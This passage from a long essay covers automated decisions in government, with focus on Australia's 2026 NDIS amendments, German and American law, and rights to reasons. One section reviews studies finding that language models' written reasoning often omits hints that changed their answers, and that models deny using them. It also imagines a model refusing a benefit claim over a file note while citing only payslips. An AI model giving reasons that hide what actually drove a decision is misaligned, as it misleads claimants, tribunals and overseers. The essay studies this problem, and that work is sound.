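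A provision that treats a program's decision as the minister's gives the citizen someone to challenge. Australia's constitution lets the High Court make orders against an "officer of the Commonwealth", which includes a minister but not a program. But the provision does not make the decision lawful. If the law requires the minister to consider an applicant's family ties and the program has no field for them, in law the minister has decided without considering them, and a court should be able to set the decision aside.

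Section 495B lets the minister replace a computer's decision only if the program was not functioning correctly and the new decision is better for the applicant. The minister cannot use this power to correct a bad decision by a program that worked as its designers intended.

### Germany's exclusion of discretion

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows a fully automated decision only if legislation permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion (*Ermessen*) is a choice about what to do once the legal conditions are met, such as whether to order someone to demolish a shed built without permission. A margin of assessment (*Beurteilungsspielraum*) is latitude in judging whether the conditions are met. Examiners have this latitude when they mark a state examination, and courts largely defer to their marks.

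Section 35a has a narrow scope. It does not govern tax or social benefits, where mass automated decisions are most useful, because those fields have their own procedural codes, which allow full automation unless something about the case calls for an official to handle it. Section 35a is also ordinary legislation, so another federal Act can depart from it. It restricts only decisions that software makes entirely alone, so it does not stop an official from approving a program's recommendation after a quick look. The same problem arises under European data protection law, which separately limits solely automated decisions.

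### Fixed rules and judgement

Applying a limit like Germany's requires distinguishing fixed rules from discretion. Brennan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a benefit. If it goes to everyone listed as a citizen in a database, a program can check the list at least as accurately as a person can. If it goes to citizens who would otherwise be at risk of poverty, somebody has to judge how likely each applicant is to become poor.

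But an agency could turn that judgement into a rule too, by treating everyone with an income below A$500 a week as at risk. A program could apply this rule to the whole country overnight. Someone with A$520 a week and large medical bills would then get nothing, because the rule's author had decided in advance that medical bills don't count. The author would have exercised the discretion once for everyone, without hearing from any of them.

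"Reasonable and necessary support" is harder to turn into a rule. Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) funds support for people with permanent and significant disabilities, and the agency that runs it must decide which supports are reasonable and necessary. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) lists what the agency must consider, including value for money, whether the support works, what family can provide and whether another public service should pay. The agency must also consider the scheme's finances, fairness between people with similar needs, and the risk that refusing support will harm family relationships. The law expects parents to provide ordinary care and transport, but not the extra help that a child needs because of a disability.

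Suppose the parents of a nine-year-old girl who cannot wash or dress herself ask for ten hours of paid help a week. A program can check her age and the hourly price limit. It could also assume, as a defensible policy choice, that any nine-year-old needs three hours of such help a week, and attribute the other seven to her disability. The decision is harder to automate if her mother has a bad back and can lift her now but probably won't be able to in a year. One careful official might approve seven hours and another five, and both could be acting lawfully. A program could produce either figure, but its designers would first have to decide how much weight to give the mother's back against the cost, which the legislation doesn't specify.

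The gap between five and seven hours is also an argument for a standard table, similar to the government's argument for the aged-care tool. The law now requires the agency to consider equity between participants. A table would treat similar families alike, but it would disadvantage families whose circumstances it leaves out.

### Learning from past decisions

Designers can train a statistical model on past decisions so that it learns how officials have balanced cost against need, instead of setting the weights themselves. Even if the model reproduces the officials' judgement, it does not necessarily exercise their discretion.

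English law already has a test for a similar case, that of officials who decide by policy. In *British Oxygen v Board of Trade* (1970), the company had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders costing about £20 each, and the Board refused a grant under its policy of not paying for items below £25. The House of Lords upheld the refusal. An authority may adopt a policy, even one precise enough to resemble a rule, as long as it remains willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

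A model trained on past decisions has trouble meeting that condition. Suppose 100 past requests look identical in the agency's records, and officials approved 40 of them for reasons such as a parent's bad back, which appeared only in letters the model never saw. A model that approves requests whose estimated chance of approval is above 50% will refuse all 100. It will match the officials' decisions in 60 cases, the most it can match by giving every request the same answer, but it will refuse all 40 requests that officials approved. Past decisions can also go out of date. A model trained before August 2026 would have learned from decisions made before Parliament told officials to treat the scheme's finances as a core consideration.

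A model of this kind mostly fixes in advance how discretion will be used. People make the choices when they select the past cases and set the cut-off, and the weights then stay the same until somebody retrains the model. A language model fits this description less well, because it can read a new letter about the mother's back and change its answer. That answers part of the objection in *British Oxygen* but raises another. Nobody has decided in advance how much the letter should count, so an official would struggle to tell a court what policy the agency had applied.

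### Two Australian bills

In 2026 Australia's Parliament received one bill to let machines exercise discretion and another to restrict this. The government's NDIS bill lets the agency's chief executive arrange for computer programs to take decisions that involve exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. Brennan and colleagues called this the most radical part of the automation provisions and said that, to their knowledge, it was unprecedented in Australian law.

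The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised explanatory memorandum* (2026) describes a much more limited power. Under that description, the chief executive must first publish a standard operating procedure that works like a decision tree, in which the answer is always yes if circumstance A, B, C or D is present and always no if E, F, G or H is. A program must be able to establish each circumstance objectively, and a human decides any case that fits none of them. In the memorandum's example, a program could approve a low-cost equipment claim if the item is on an approved list and consistent with the person's plan.

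Part of the disagreement comes from how "evaluative determination" is defined. Under the NDIS legislation, the chief executive must be "satisfied" that a claim arrived on time, and being satisfied is a state of mind. Counting the days since a service is therefore an "evaluative determination", though no one would normally call it a judgement. After *Pintarich*, it made sense to draft the power broadly enough to cover mental processes this trivial. The agency also wanted the power because of its workload. It processes more than 660,000 claims a day, which would take 55,000 hours of staff time at five minutes each.

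Even a time limit can involve discretion. The new law cuts the time limit for claims from two years to 90 days, but the chief executive may accept a late claim in exceptional circumstances. If a man spends three months in hospital and claims on day 100, a program that rejects everything after day 90 has applied the limit without the exception. For the exception to be considered, either a person must see his claim before it is rejected or he must know to ask for it. The department says that people will continue to assess claims unsuitable for automation, but a program can hardly distinguish late claims that have a good reason for the delay from those that don't.

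The powers also reach beyond payments. The bill lists all of section 33, which covers what goes into a person's plan under the older rules, although the department says it wants automation there to sort supports into groups. The minister can add further provisions by an instrument that Parliament may disallow. If evaluation is involved, the minister need only be satisfied that adding them is "appropriate". Brennan and colleagues objected that this could in theory lead to the automation of the entire scheme. They also pointed out that Parliament cannot disallow the operating procedure, where most of the discretion would be exercised.

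They have a good legal argument, taken from the New South Wales Ombudsman. If automation stops an official from genuinely exercising a discretion that a statute confers, the system is inconsistent with the statute and its outputs are unlawful. But the argument depends on what the statute allows, and Parliament can change the statute. Once an Act lets the chief executive settle some outcomes in advance, doing so is no longer a failure to exercise the discretion as the law requires. The remaining objection is about fairness to people whose circumstances nobody foresaw, and the department's answer depends on the operating procedure referring enough of their cases to a person.

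The bill's effect on review is also disputed. In a 2026 article for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS), Santow and Sacher warned that the bill would remove the usual internal review of automated decisions by a more senior officer. The department maintains in its revised memorandum that existing rights of review continue. Attributing every automated decision to the chief executive also made an exemption necessary, as the memorandum shows. NDIS law normally bars people from reviewing decisions they were involved in making, but the bill allows the chief executive to review decisions that the law treats as the chief executive's own. This is less troubling if the chief executive has never seen the case, but then the law is attributing the decision to someone who did not make it.

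Amendments in the House of Representatives added some transparency. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), the agency must publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start, and an independent reviewer will examine the bill's changes in 2029. People with Disability Australia's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) had proposed banning automated decision-making altogether. Parliament passed the bill on 19 August without that ban, and it became law the next day. abilityNEWS's *The Week that Was* (2026) counted 63 Senate amendments, none of which independents or disability advocates had wanted.

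Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced the opposing bill on 7 September. It would cover the whole federal government, and Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) promises human oversight and override for high-risk decisions. According to a summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), it would prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements, with some exceptions. It would regulate automation that other laws authorise, presumably including the NDIS powers passed three weeks before the bill was introduced, but would grant no new powers to automate. OPAX, which tracks parliamentary business, records no progress since the bill's introduction, and it cannot pass the House without government votes.

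The government's general framework for automated decisions is further behind. The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended in 2023 that the government consider one, and the Attorney-General's Department finished a public consultation in January 2025. Chaney (2026), in *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions*, complained that little had changed since before Robodebt. The existing mandatory policy covers only AI, so it would not cover fixed-rule systems such as Robodebt and the aged-care tool. In July 2026 the government announced that it would regulate automated decisions, led by the Attorney-General (iTnews, *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*). When Chaney introduced her bill two months later, there was still no legislated framework, and The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) found no government commitment to safeguards. The government had therefore obtained power to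 automate evaluative decisions in one of its most sensitive schemes before it settled the general rules for all schemes.

### The American argument

American lawyers have mostly asked whether agencies need new legislation. Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that existing doctrine can accommodate decisions by machine learning. Congress may give an agency power if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide it. A learning algorithm needs a precisely stated objective, so using one should easily meet that requirement. Officials choose the objective and can switch the program off, so it is their tool and they keep the power. To decide whether a procedure is constitutionally fair, courts weigh the person's interest, the risk of error and the cost to government, and an accurate algorithm may do well on all three.

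For now, Congress can give agencies broad discretion. The Supreme Court has not struck down a statute for lacking an intelligible principle since 1935, and in 2025 it declined to revive the nondelegation doctrine. But that doctrine governs the power Congress gives an agency, whereas automation concerns how the agency then delegates that power. A federal appeals court held in 2004 that agencies are presumed free to delegate to their own subordinates, but can delegate to outsiders only if Congress has authorised it. Software fits neither category neatly. A program that an agency's staff wrote and understand resembles a subordinate's work, while a secret formula bought from a company, like the one behind COMPAS, is much closer to an outsider's.

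Coglianese and Lehr's point about objectives is weaker, because an objective can be precise and still differ from the one in the statute. When the IRS looked for overclaimed credits instead of all unpaid tax, both targets were clear, but they led to audits of very different people. A phrase such as "reasonable and necessary" gives officials several considerations without ranking them, so whoever writes the objective has to add a ranking that the legislature never chose. The point also applies poorly to language models, because an agency that instructs one in ordinary English has not supplied a mathematical objective for the decision.

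The main dispute is whether software is merely a tool. Agencies have always relied on instruments, but an inspector who uses a thermometer does not delegate power to it, because the inspector still decides what the law requires at the temperature it measures. A deciding system does both the measuring and the deciding. Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron objected in *The Automated Administrative State* (2021) that Congress gives agencies broad powers because their staff have expertise and can use judgement. An agency that buys a system its staff do not understand loses the qualities that justified giving it the power. This is a strong objection to careless purchasing, but it has less force against an agency that builds its own system and keeps the experts who can question it.

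Accuracy also does not fully resolve the procedural concern. Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) argues that automation blurs the line between making a rule, on which American agencies must often consult the public, and applying it to one person. Programmers who translate a policy into code can change it without anyone noticing. In Colorado, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system between 2004 and 2007. A hearing for one claimant examines that claimant's facts, so it is poorly suited to revealing that the code departs from the law.

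More recently, scholars have tried to adapt administrative law to these problems. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, compares AI systems with expert agencies, which also know more than the bodies that supervise them and may drift from their purpose. The comparison suggests delegating only for specific and limited purposes, keeping some decisions for people, and requiring a system to give its true reasons instead of plausible ones composed afterwards. Caputo is writing about the governance of AI itself, such as setting the thresholds at which a company must test a model for danger. In that setting, an AI might do the research and make a proposal, which an accountable person would accept or reject. The comparison is limited because, unlike an agency's staff, a program has no career to lose.

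Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, turns from AI governance to ordinary government. American agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, of which 445 were "high-impact". Caputo proposes that each system used in an official action should have a dossier recording its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. An agency would have to follow a formal process whenever an update changed a model enough to amount to amending the rule. That would meet much of Citron's objection, since agencies could no longer treat a change of policy as maintenance. The threshold would be hard to set, because an update might leave the overall refusal rate at 20% while reversing the outcome for thousands of people in each direction.

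Caputo also proposes "deference to audit", under which courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. One audit could support many decisions, so the work of oversight would grow more slowly than the number of cases. This suits questions such as whether a program reliably detects late claims better than it suits the nine-year-old's claim. An audit might show that the program gives families the right number of hours on average, but her parents' complaint is that it took no account of her mother's back.

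## Giving reasons

If an agency approves five hours of care a week for a nine-year-old, her parents will want to know why it did not approve seven. Public bodies usually answer such questions in a decision letter. A current language model can often write a clearer letter than a busy official, but whether it is an adequate substitute for the official's letter depends on the purpose of giving reasons.

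### What reasons are for

People need to know the reasons for a decision in order to contest it. If the parents learn that the agency assumed the mother could do all the lifting, they can send a doctor's letter about her back, but if they are told only that their request "did not meet the criteria", they have to guess what to send. Courts and tribunals need reasons too, because an unlawful process can produce the same result as a lawful one. An official who never opened the file might arrive at the same five hours as a careful one, and a judge needs a record of the reasoning to tell the two apart.

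Having to write reasons also disciplines the writer. Judges sometimes say that an opinion "won't write", meaning that they reached a conclusion, tried to justify it on paper and found that the argument failed. Writing provides this check only if it comes before the decision is final and the writer would be unwilling to sign a bad argument.

Reasons matter even when the decision is right, because a public body that gives them treats the person affected as someone entitled to a justification. People with no grounds for appeal can still reasonably resent being refused without an explanation.

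### One refusal, four kinds of reason

An explanation identifies what produced an outcome, while a justification shows why the outcome was lawful and right. For example, a cleaner in Adelaide might claim a benefit for people with an income of no more than A$1,000 a fortnight. The agency's software records her income as A$1,040 and refuses the claim. But A$90 of that is her employer's repayment of her bus fares, and under the legislation repaid expenses are not income. Her income is therefore A$950, and she qualifies. The software's inclusion of the bus fares explains the refusal but does not justify it.

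A refusal can also have a justification that does not explain it. Suppose the cleaner did earn A$1,040, which is over the income limit, but the software refused her because it had confused her with a namesake who earns A$3,000. A letter citing the limit would justify the refusal but hide the matching error, and the next person the software misidentifies may be eligible.

When an agency promises the cleaner "an explanation", it could mean any of several things.

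| Kind of reason | What her letter would say | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Feature ranking | "Income counted for 70% of the result, household size for 20% and length of residence for 10%." | Helps engineers find faults, and can show a court that the system used a forbidden factor |
| Counterfactual | "With A$40 less income you would have qualified." | Shows how close she was, and helps people plan if they can change their circumstances |
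| Published rule | "The limit is A$1,000 a fortnight, not counting repaid expenses." | Lets anyone compare the agency's rule with the legislation |
| Legal reason | "The Act sets a limit of A$1,000 a fortnight. Your employer reported A$1,040, and we treated all of it as income." | Gives her a finding to contest and a tribunal something to review |

The feature ranking is useless to the cleaner, who already knew that income mattered. The counterfactual might prompt her to check her payslip, but it is based on the wrong figure and, read literally, implies that she should work fewer hours. The published rule would help her only if she knew which payments the agency had counted. The rule is more useful to advice charities and members of parliament, who could examine little of the aged-care tool until the department published information about its algorithm.

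Only the legal reason shows her where the mistake is. It also serves the other purposes of giving reasons. An official who had to write "we treated all of it as income" might have stopped to ask whether that was right, and the reason gives her a justification she can accept or dispute. But the reason has to be true. If the software had actually confused her with her namesake, the same letter would lead her and the tribunal to look for the mistake in the wrong place.

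### Reasons for the public

Lazar (2022) argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* that officials owe reasons mainly to the political community, rather than to the person a decision affects. Anyone who governs others through software can shape their lives without their being able to do the same in return, which threatens their freedom and equality. Lazar holds that good results are not enough to make this acceptable. The power-holder must also have the community's authorisation and keep to the limits it has set. People cannot enforce those limits or withdraw their authorisation if they cannot tell how the power is used. A reasonably competent citizen must therefore be able to find out, which requires that the powerful can explain their systems.

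Lazar illustrates the point about authority with a town that appoints 1,000 litter wardens by a secret computer draw and keeps no record. A warden who orders someone to pick up litter cannot prove the appointment. Lazar concludes that the town tried to give the wardens authority and failed.

On this view, an agency must be able to show which rules its system applies, what data it learned from, whether a trivial change in the data would reverse a result, and which people made the important choices. It doesn't have to explain every refusal, as long as it could if asked. If publishing an explanation of the system would help people cheat, the agency can give it privately to the public's representatives. This would suit a tax authority's method of choosing whom to audit. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) summarizes the version of the argument published in 2024 as treating explanation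 as a democratic duty rather than a matter of individuals understanding their own results.

The most serious objection to requiring reasons is that accuracy matters more. Most patients would choose a drug that works better over one that doctors understand better. Suppose an opaque system wrongly refuses 1,000 of every 100,000 benefit claims, and a transparent one wrongly refuses 5,000. Requiring the transparent system would then mean 4,000 more wrongful refusals. Lazar replies that medicine is a special case, because trials can verify that a drug works, and patients have good reason to trust doctors, whose interests largely match their own. Governments often use software to predict human behaviour, where there may be no reliable test of accuracy, and claimants' interests often conflict with the agency's. Even a system that decides accurately can still exercise unaccountable power.

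This reply is convincing for a score that predicts child neglect, but less so for the cleaner's claim, because an auditor can check a random sample of refusals against the legislation. But an agency that did this and published the results would already be explaining a good deal about how it used its power. The objection is therefore strongest where Lazar's demands are easiest to meet. A more practical weakness of those demands is that an agency could meet them with an excellent report to parliament and still send the cleaner a letter she cannot use.

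### A right for the person affected

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2021) begins with the individual, using the example of Kafka's novel *The Trial*, whose main character is arrested and executed without learning the charge. He cannot obey rules he does not know or contest a decision he does not understand. He lacks what Vredenburgh calls "informed self-advocacy", which covers having a say in the rules, planning one's life around them and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes. It matters most in institutions that people cannot avoid, such as courts and benefit agencies.

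For this to support a right, explanations must protect people better than the alternatives do. One alternative is to give people evidence and let them draw their own conclusions. Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder who was turned down for a series of low-skilled jobs that required personality tests. A friend told him that he had scored "red". Behm's father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most people in Behm's position would not have known what to do with the same evidence.

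The right must also be affordable for agencies, which creates a dilemma for Vredenburgh. An explanation simple enough for the cleaner to follow may leave out what mattered in her case, while an accurate one tailored to her may cost the agency too much. Vredenburgh answers that agencies owe people a high-level account of the rules and the reasons for them, and free experts to help them use it. Caseworkers used to do much of this. When Indiana automated its welfare system, people received notices citing "failure to cooperate" and no longer had anyone to ring who could tell them which form lacked a signature.

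That answer works for written rules. For a complicated statistical model, the high-level account may come from a simpler model that engineers build to imitate it. If the imitation matches the original in 95% of cases, 500 of every 10,000 people will be given a rule that does not produce their actual result. Vredenburgh accepts that some systems are hard to simplify. In those cases, if the stakes are high and the decision concerns harms or entitlements, the right forbids opaque procedures that keep people from understanding how to meet the rules. That would exclude many models from benefit decisions. The free experts may be harder to obtain, since agencies often automate to save on caseworkers' salaries.

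### Secret formulas in American courts

American courts have treated similar problems as questions of due process, the constitutional requirement that government follow fair procedures when it takes away someone's liberty or property. A teacher's contract or a disabled person's care can count as property here.

Houston's school district rated teachers with software from the company SAS that compared pupils' test results with a statistical model's predictions. Teachers could lose their jobs over low scores. SAS kept its code secret, so teachers could not check their scores, and the district did not check them either. Correcting one teacher's score would have meant rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which might have changed everyone else's.

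In 2017 a federal judge, Stephen Smith, refused to dismiss the teachers' due process claim. He thought that if a secret formula was incompatible with due process, the remedy was to stop the district from using it for such decisions, not to make the company reveal it. The case never reached trial because the district settled, agreeing not to use the scores to dismiss teachers as long as nobody could verify them.

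Idaho used a formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities, and many budgets fell sharply. The state at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued and obtained it. According to the ACLU, the state had thrown away about two-thirds of the records it had collected to build the formula, because they contained errors or made no sense. A federal judge ruled in 2016 that the state's method violated due process.

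Arkansas lost a related case in 2018 on narrower grounds. A state court stopped the use of an algorithm that had cut home-care hours, because the agency had not properly consulted the public before adopting it. The litigation also revealed that the software had mishandled cerebral palsy.

The formulas in Houston and Idaho nearly settled the outcome, whereas in *Loomis* Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed a secret score as one consideration among several. Idaho's formula would have meant little to most of the people whose budgets it cut, but their lawyers and experts needed it to find out what was wrong, which a plain-language letter could not have shown them. The person affected therefore needs a concise reason, and full technical disclosure must also go to someone who can examine it.

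### The European right to an explanation

The leading European case on giving reasons for automated decisions is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). It began when a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also gave her a score that suggested her credit was very good, so the assessment it described could not have led to the refusal.

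The Court held that EU data protection law gives people a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A company cannot satisfy this by handing over a mathematical formula or a description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. For a profile like this one, it might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result. If a company objects that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the material to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court held that EU law does not allow an Austrian law that generally denied access in such cases.

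The words "actually applied" rule out a plausible story that the company composes afterwards, but it is hard to check whether an explanation is true. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the woman would need the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers. The Court did not give her a right to all that, but a regulator or judge who receives the secret material can make the comparison for her. A counterfactual may also be adequate when a phone company refuses a contract but not when an agency refuses a benefit, because the company may choose its customers, within limits, while the agency has to show that the law permitted its refusal.

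This right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that an official makes based on a system's output. If such a decision significantly affects people in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies to most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including deciding who is eligible for public benefits.

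Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed other parts of the Act, including the provisions that classify those listed uses as high-risk, which now apply from 2 December 2027. The right therefore applies before the category it depends on, and it is doubtful that anyone could enforce it in the meantime. High-risk systems intended for public authorities and already in use have until August 2030 to comply. That deadline is also listed in the *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. A claimant refused by an existing benefits system in 2028 may have to rely on older law. The Act also does not count software as AI if it only follows rules that people wrote, so Robodebt's arithmetic would fall outside Article 86.

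### Reasons that a language model writes

European law requires an explanation of the procedure actually applied. A good deal of experimental evidence now supports Rystrøm and colleagues' warning that a language model's stated reasons may not be the real ones.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was on average longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so more detail does not necessarily make an explanation more honest.

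A benefit file can contain hints too. Suppose a caseworker once wrote "probably working cash in hand" on the cleaner's file. A model might refuse her claim because of that note, then write a careful explanation that cites only her payslips. She would contest the payslip evidence, and neither she nor the tribunal would learn that the note had caused the refusal.

Asking the model directly may not help. *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning* (Walden, 2026) extended the hint experiment by asking models about unusual content in the question. The models' answers denied using the hints even when the instructions allowed it and the experiments showed that the hints had changed the result.

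Artificial hints might exaggerate the problem, so Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) used ordinary questions in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They asked models whether one thing was bigger or earlier than another, and separately asked the same question with the two things swapped. Some models answered "yes" to both, or "no" to both, and gave plausible arguments each time. This pattern was systematic in 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o mini and 7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. The stronger models did much better, and newer models have since replaced all of these.

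*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it got 95, the model described the method taught in school, adding the units and carrying the one. That explanation justifies the answer but does not describe how the model reached it.

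More encouragingly, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in 2025 that models' written reasoning almost always revealed that they had used a hint if using it took several steps of work. A model that needs to write out its working tends to leave a usable record. This suggests that written reasoning is more reliable for complicated decisions than for easy ones. That is a problem for benefit agencies, because refusals like the cleaner's are easy decisions.

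An agency can avoid much of the problem by making the decision with a program that applies fixed rules and using the language model only to put the result into plain English. The program would record that income of A$1,040 exceeded the limit, and anyone could compare the letter with that record. This check is not possible when the model itself weighs the evidence, as it would for the nine-year-old's care hours.

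### Checking reasons against the law

Software can check whether the stated reason for a decision would justify it, even if nobody can establish what produced the decision. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026) built such a checker for CalFresh, California's food-assistance programme. They used a language model to translate the programme's regulations and the reason in each official notice into logical statements. A solver, a program that tests whether a set of statements can all be true together, then determined whether the reason supported the outcome.

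One notice ended a San Diego man's benefits because his gross income exceeded the limit for a household of one. The records listed his income as $2,678.41 a month and the limit as $2,082, so the solver accepted the reason. When the researchers changed the outcome to "eligible" but kept the reason, the solver rejected the combination and identified the regulation on gross income. They tested 50 past cases this way, each with its real outcome and with the opposite one, and report an overall accuracy of 97.7%.

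The test was easy, because no agency is likely to approve a claim on the ground that the applicant earns too much. The checker was also less precise about which regulation a bad reason violated. Its F1 score, which would be 1 if it named all the right provisions and no wrong ones, ranged from 0.83 for citizenship to 0.51 for income. If the checker always included the right provision, as the paper suggests it generally did, a score of 0.51 means it named about three provisions for every correct one. That still helps a lawyer who would otherwise have to search the whole manual.

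The San Diego man's own complaint was that someone had told him his unemployment benefit would not count as income. The hearing found that it did count, but the notice had not listed which payments the county had included. A notice with the same wording could pass the check even if the county had wrongly counted something, provided the checker took the county's total as correct. The cleaner's letter might pass for the same reason. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla state that the checker assesses the justification, not the decision, and cannot capture discretionary judgements. An agency could sensibly use it to stop bad letters before they go out, but passing the check would not show that a letter was true.

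### Human officials rationalise too

Defenders of automation reply, with strong evidence, that people are no better at reporting why they decided as they did. *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* (Dhami, 2003) studied bail hearings in two London courts. The law required magistrates to weigh matters such as the seriousness of the offence and the defendant's record and community ties. But in one court, a simple rule predicted about nine in ten decisions from what the prosecution had requested and what the police or an earlier court had done.

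American asylum cases provide similar evidence. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag found that one immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants, while another in the same building granted it to 88%. Which judge heard a case obviously mattered a great deal, but the reasons either judge could give from the applicant's own case would not have included it.

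Lazar answers that public explanations do not depend on anyone's private motives. An agency can show what procedure it followed, what evidence it used and whether it treated similar cases alike without looking into an official's mind. This is right, and it also weakens the case against language models. A rationalisation can be good enough to let someone contest a stated finding, because a tribunal can check whether the cleaner earned A$1,040 regardless of who or what wrote the letter and what really prompted the refusal.

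Reasons written by a language model do not discipline decisions well enough. A conscientious official who cannot justify a refusal may change the decision, and one who signs a dishonest letter risks disgrace. A language model will write a fluent refusal or a fluent approval of the same claim on request, so a well-written letter is no evidence that the decision survived an attempt to justify it. A hidden influence can also be harder to notice in a model. Comparison with colleagues exposed the harsh judge in Miami, but if one model decides every case in the country, there may be no other decision-maker to compare it with.

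In another respect, a model is easier to test than an official. An agency can run the cleaner's file through a model a thousand times with the caseworker's note and a thousand times without it, whereas an official can't forget the file and decide it again without the note. If the model refuses her 60% of the time with the note and 10% without, the note affects the decision, regardless of the reasons given in the letter. An agency that ran such tests routinely would know more about what influences its decisions than it did when its staff made them.

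## Answerability: who can be called to account

An agency might discover by testing its model that a caseworker's old note caused the Adelaide cleaner's claim to be refused. This helps her only if somebody has to come before the tribunal, admit it and say what the agency will do about other claimants with notes like hers. Some philosophers have argued for two decades that when a machine learns its own rules, there may be nobody who can fairly be held responsible for the result. Their argument is mostly about blame. Answerability requires only that someone explain and defend what happened, so someone may still be answerable even if these philosophers are right.

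### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias gave the argument its name in *The responsibility gap* (2004). We normally hold the maker or operator of a machine responsible for what it does, because they determine its behaviour and can predict it. Matthias thought this stopped working once machines could learn. With a premise about the machine itself added, the argument runs as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
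2. Nobody has enough control over what a learning system does, because it forms its rules from data and no programmer writes them.
3. For the same reason, nobody can foresee what it will do in a particular case.
4. The system itself cannot be responsible.
5. So when a learning system causes harm, there may be no one who is responsible.

Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) is a well-known defence of the claim that a machine cannot be held responsible. Sparrow imagined an autonomous weapon that chooses to bomb soldiers who have surrendered. He argued that it would be unfair to blame the programmers, who may have warned that the weapon could pick its own targets, or the commander, whose orders did not determine the attack. Punishing the weapon makes no sense either, since it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is wrong, because in war somebody must be responsible for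 each killing. Matthias, more resigned, thought people would not give up autonomous machines and so would have to face the gap in responsibility.

### What an agency controls and can foresee

A public agency does not control each output of a learning system, but it decides whether to use the system, which claims to give it, what records it uses, where the cut-off lies and whether anyone reviews a refusal before it goes out. It can also switch the system off. Managers have about as much control over their staff, and we hold them responsible for whom they hire and how they supervise them. Matthias was also writing about machines that keep learning in use, whereas a typical government model stays the same until somebody retrains it, so the agency can test each version. His argument does not apply to Robodebt and the aged-care tool, because people wrote every rule.

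Nobody can foresee whether an AI system will get a particular case wrong, but an agency can usually foresee roughly how many errors it will make across many cases. Suppose tests show that a model wrongly refuses 3% of eligible people, and an agency uses it on 200,000 eligible claimants a year. The agency can foresee about 6,000 wrongful refusals a year, and it accepted them when it switched the system on. An agency that ran no tests is in a worse position, because it could have found out the error rate and didn't.

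Some errors are harder to predict, because a supplier may update a language model overnight or a claim may be unlike anything in the tests. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that officials can still take responsibility, because they can check a system's output without understanding its internal workings. If a program lists where two documents disagree, for example, a reader can check the list against both documents. Schmitz and Bryson think such checks will always be possible in government as long as people can read the laws that go in and the decisions that come out, but I doubt that holds everywhere.

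An official can check a letter against the payslips it mentions, but cannot tell from a family's file whether a child-neglect score of 14 is correct.

The argument also depends on every person involved failing to meet the conditions for responsibility. In an agency, people signed the contract, set the cut-off and received the complaints, and usually at least one of them could have done better. Sometimes a careful agency tests its system well and a harmful error still gets through. There may be nobody to blame for that, but the same is true when a well-trained official makes an honest mistake.

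### Answering without personal fault

Governments have long separated answering from blame. In 1954 the British agriculture minister, Thomas Dugdale, resigned after an inquiry criticised how officials had handled farmland at Crichel Down in Dorset, which the state had taken for bombing practice. In the debate that followed, the home secretary, David Maxwell Fyfe, said that a minister need not defend an official's reprehensible conduct if the minister knew nothing about it, but must still account to Parliament for the fact that something went wrong. This duty comes with the office, whether or not the minister could have controlled or foreseen what happened.

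So even if Matthias is right that nobody deserves blame for a model's mistake, Parliament still has someone to question.

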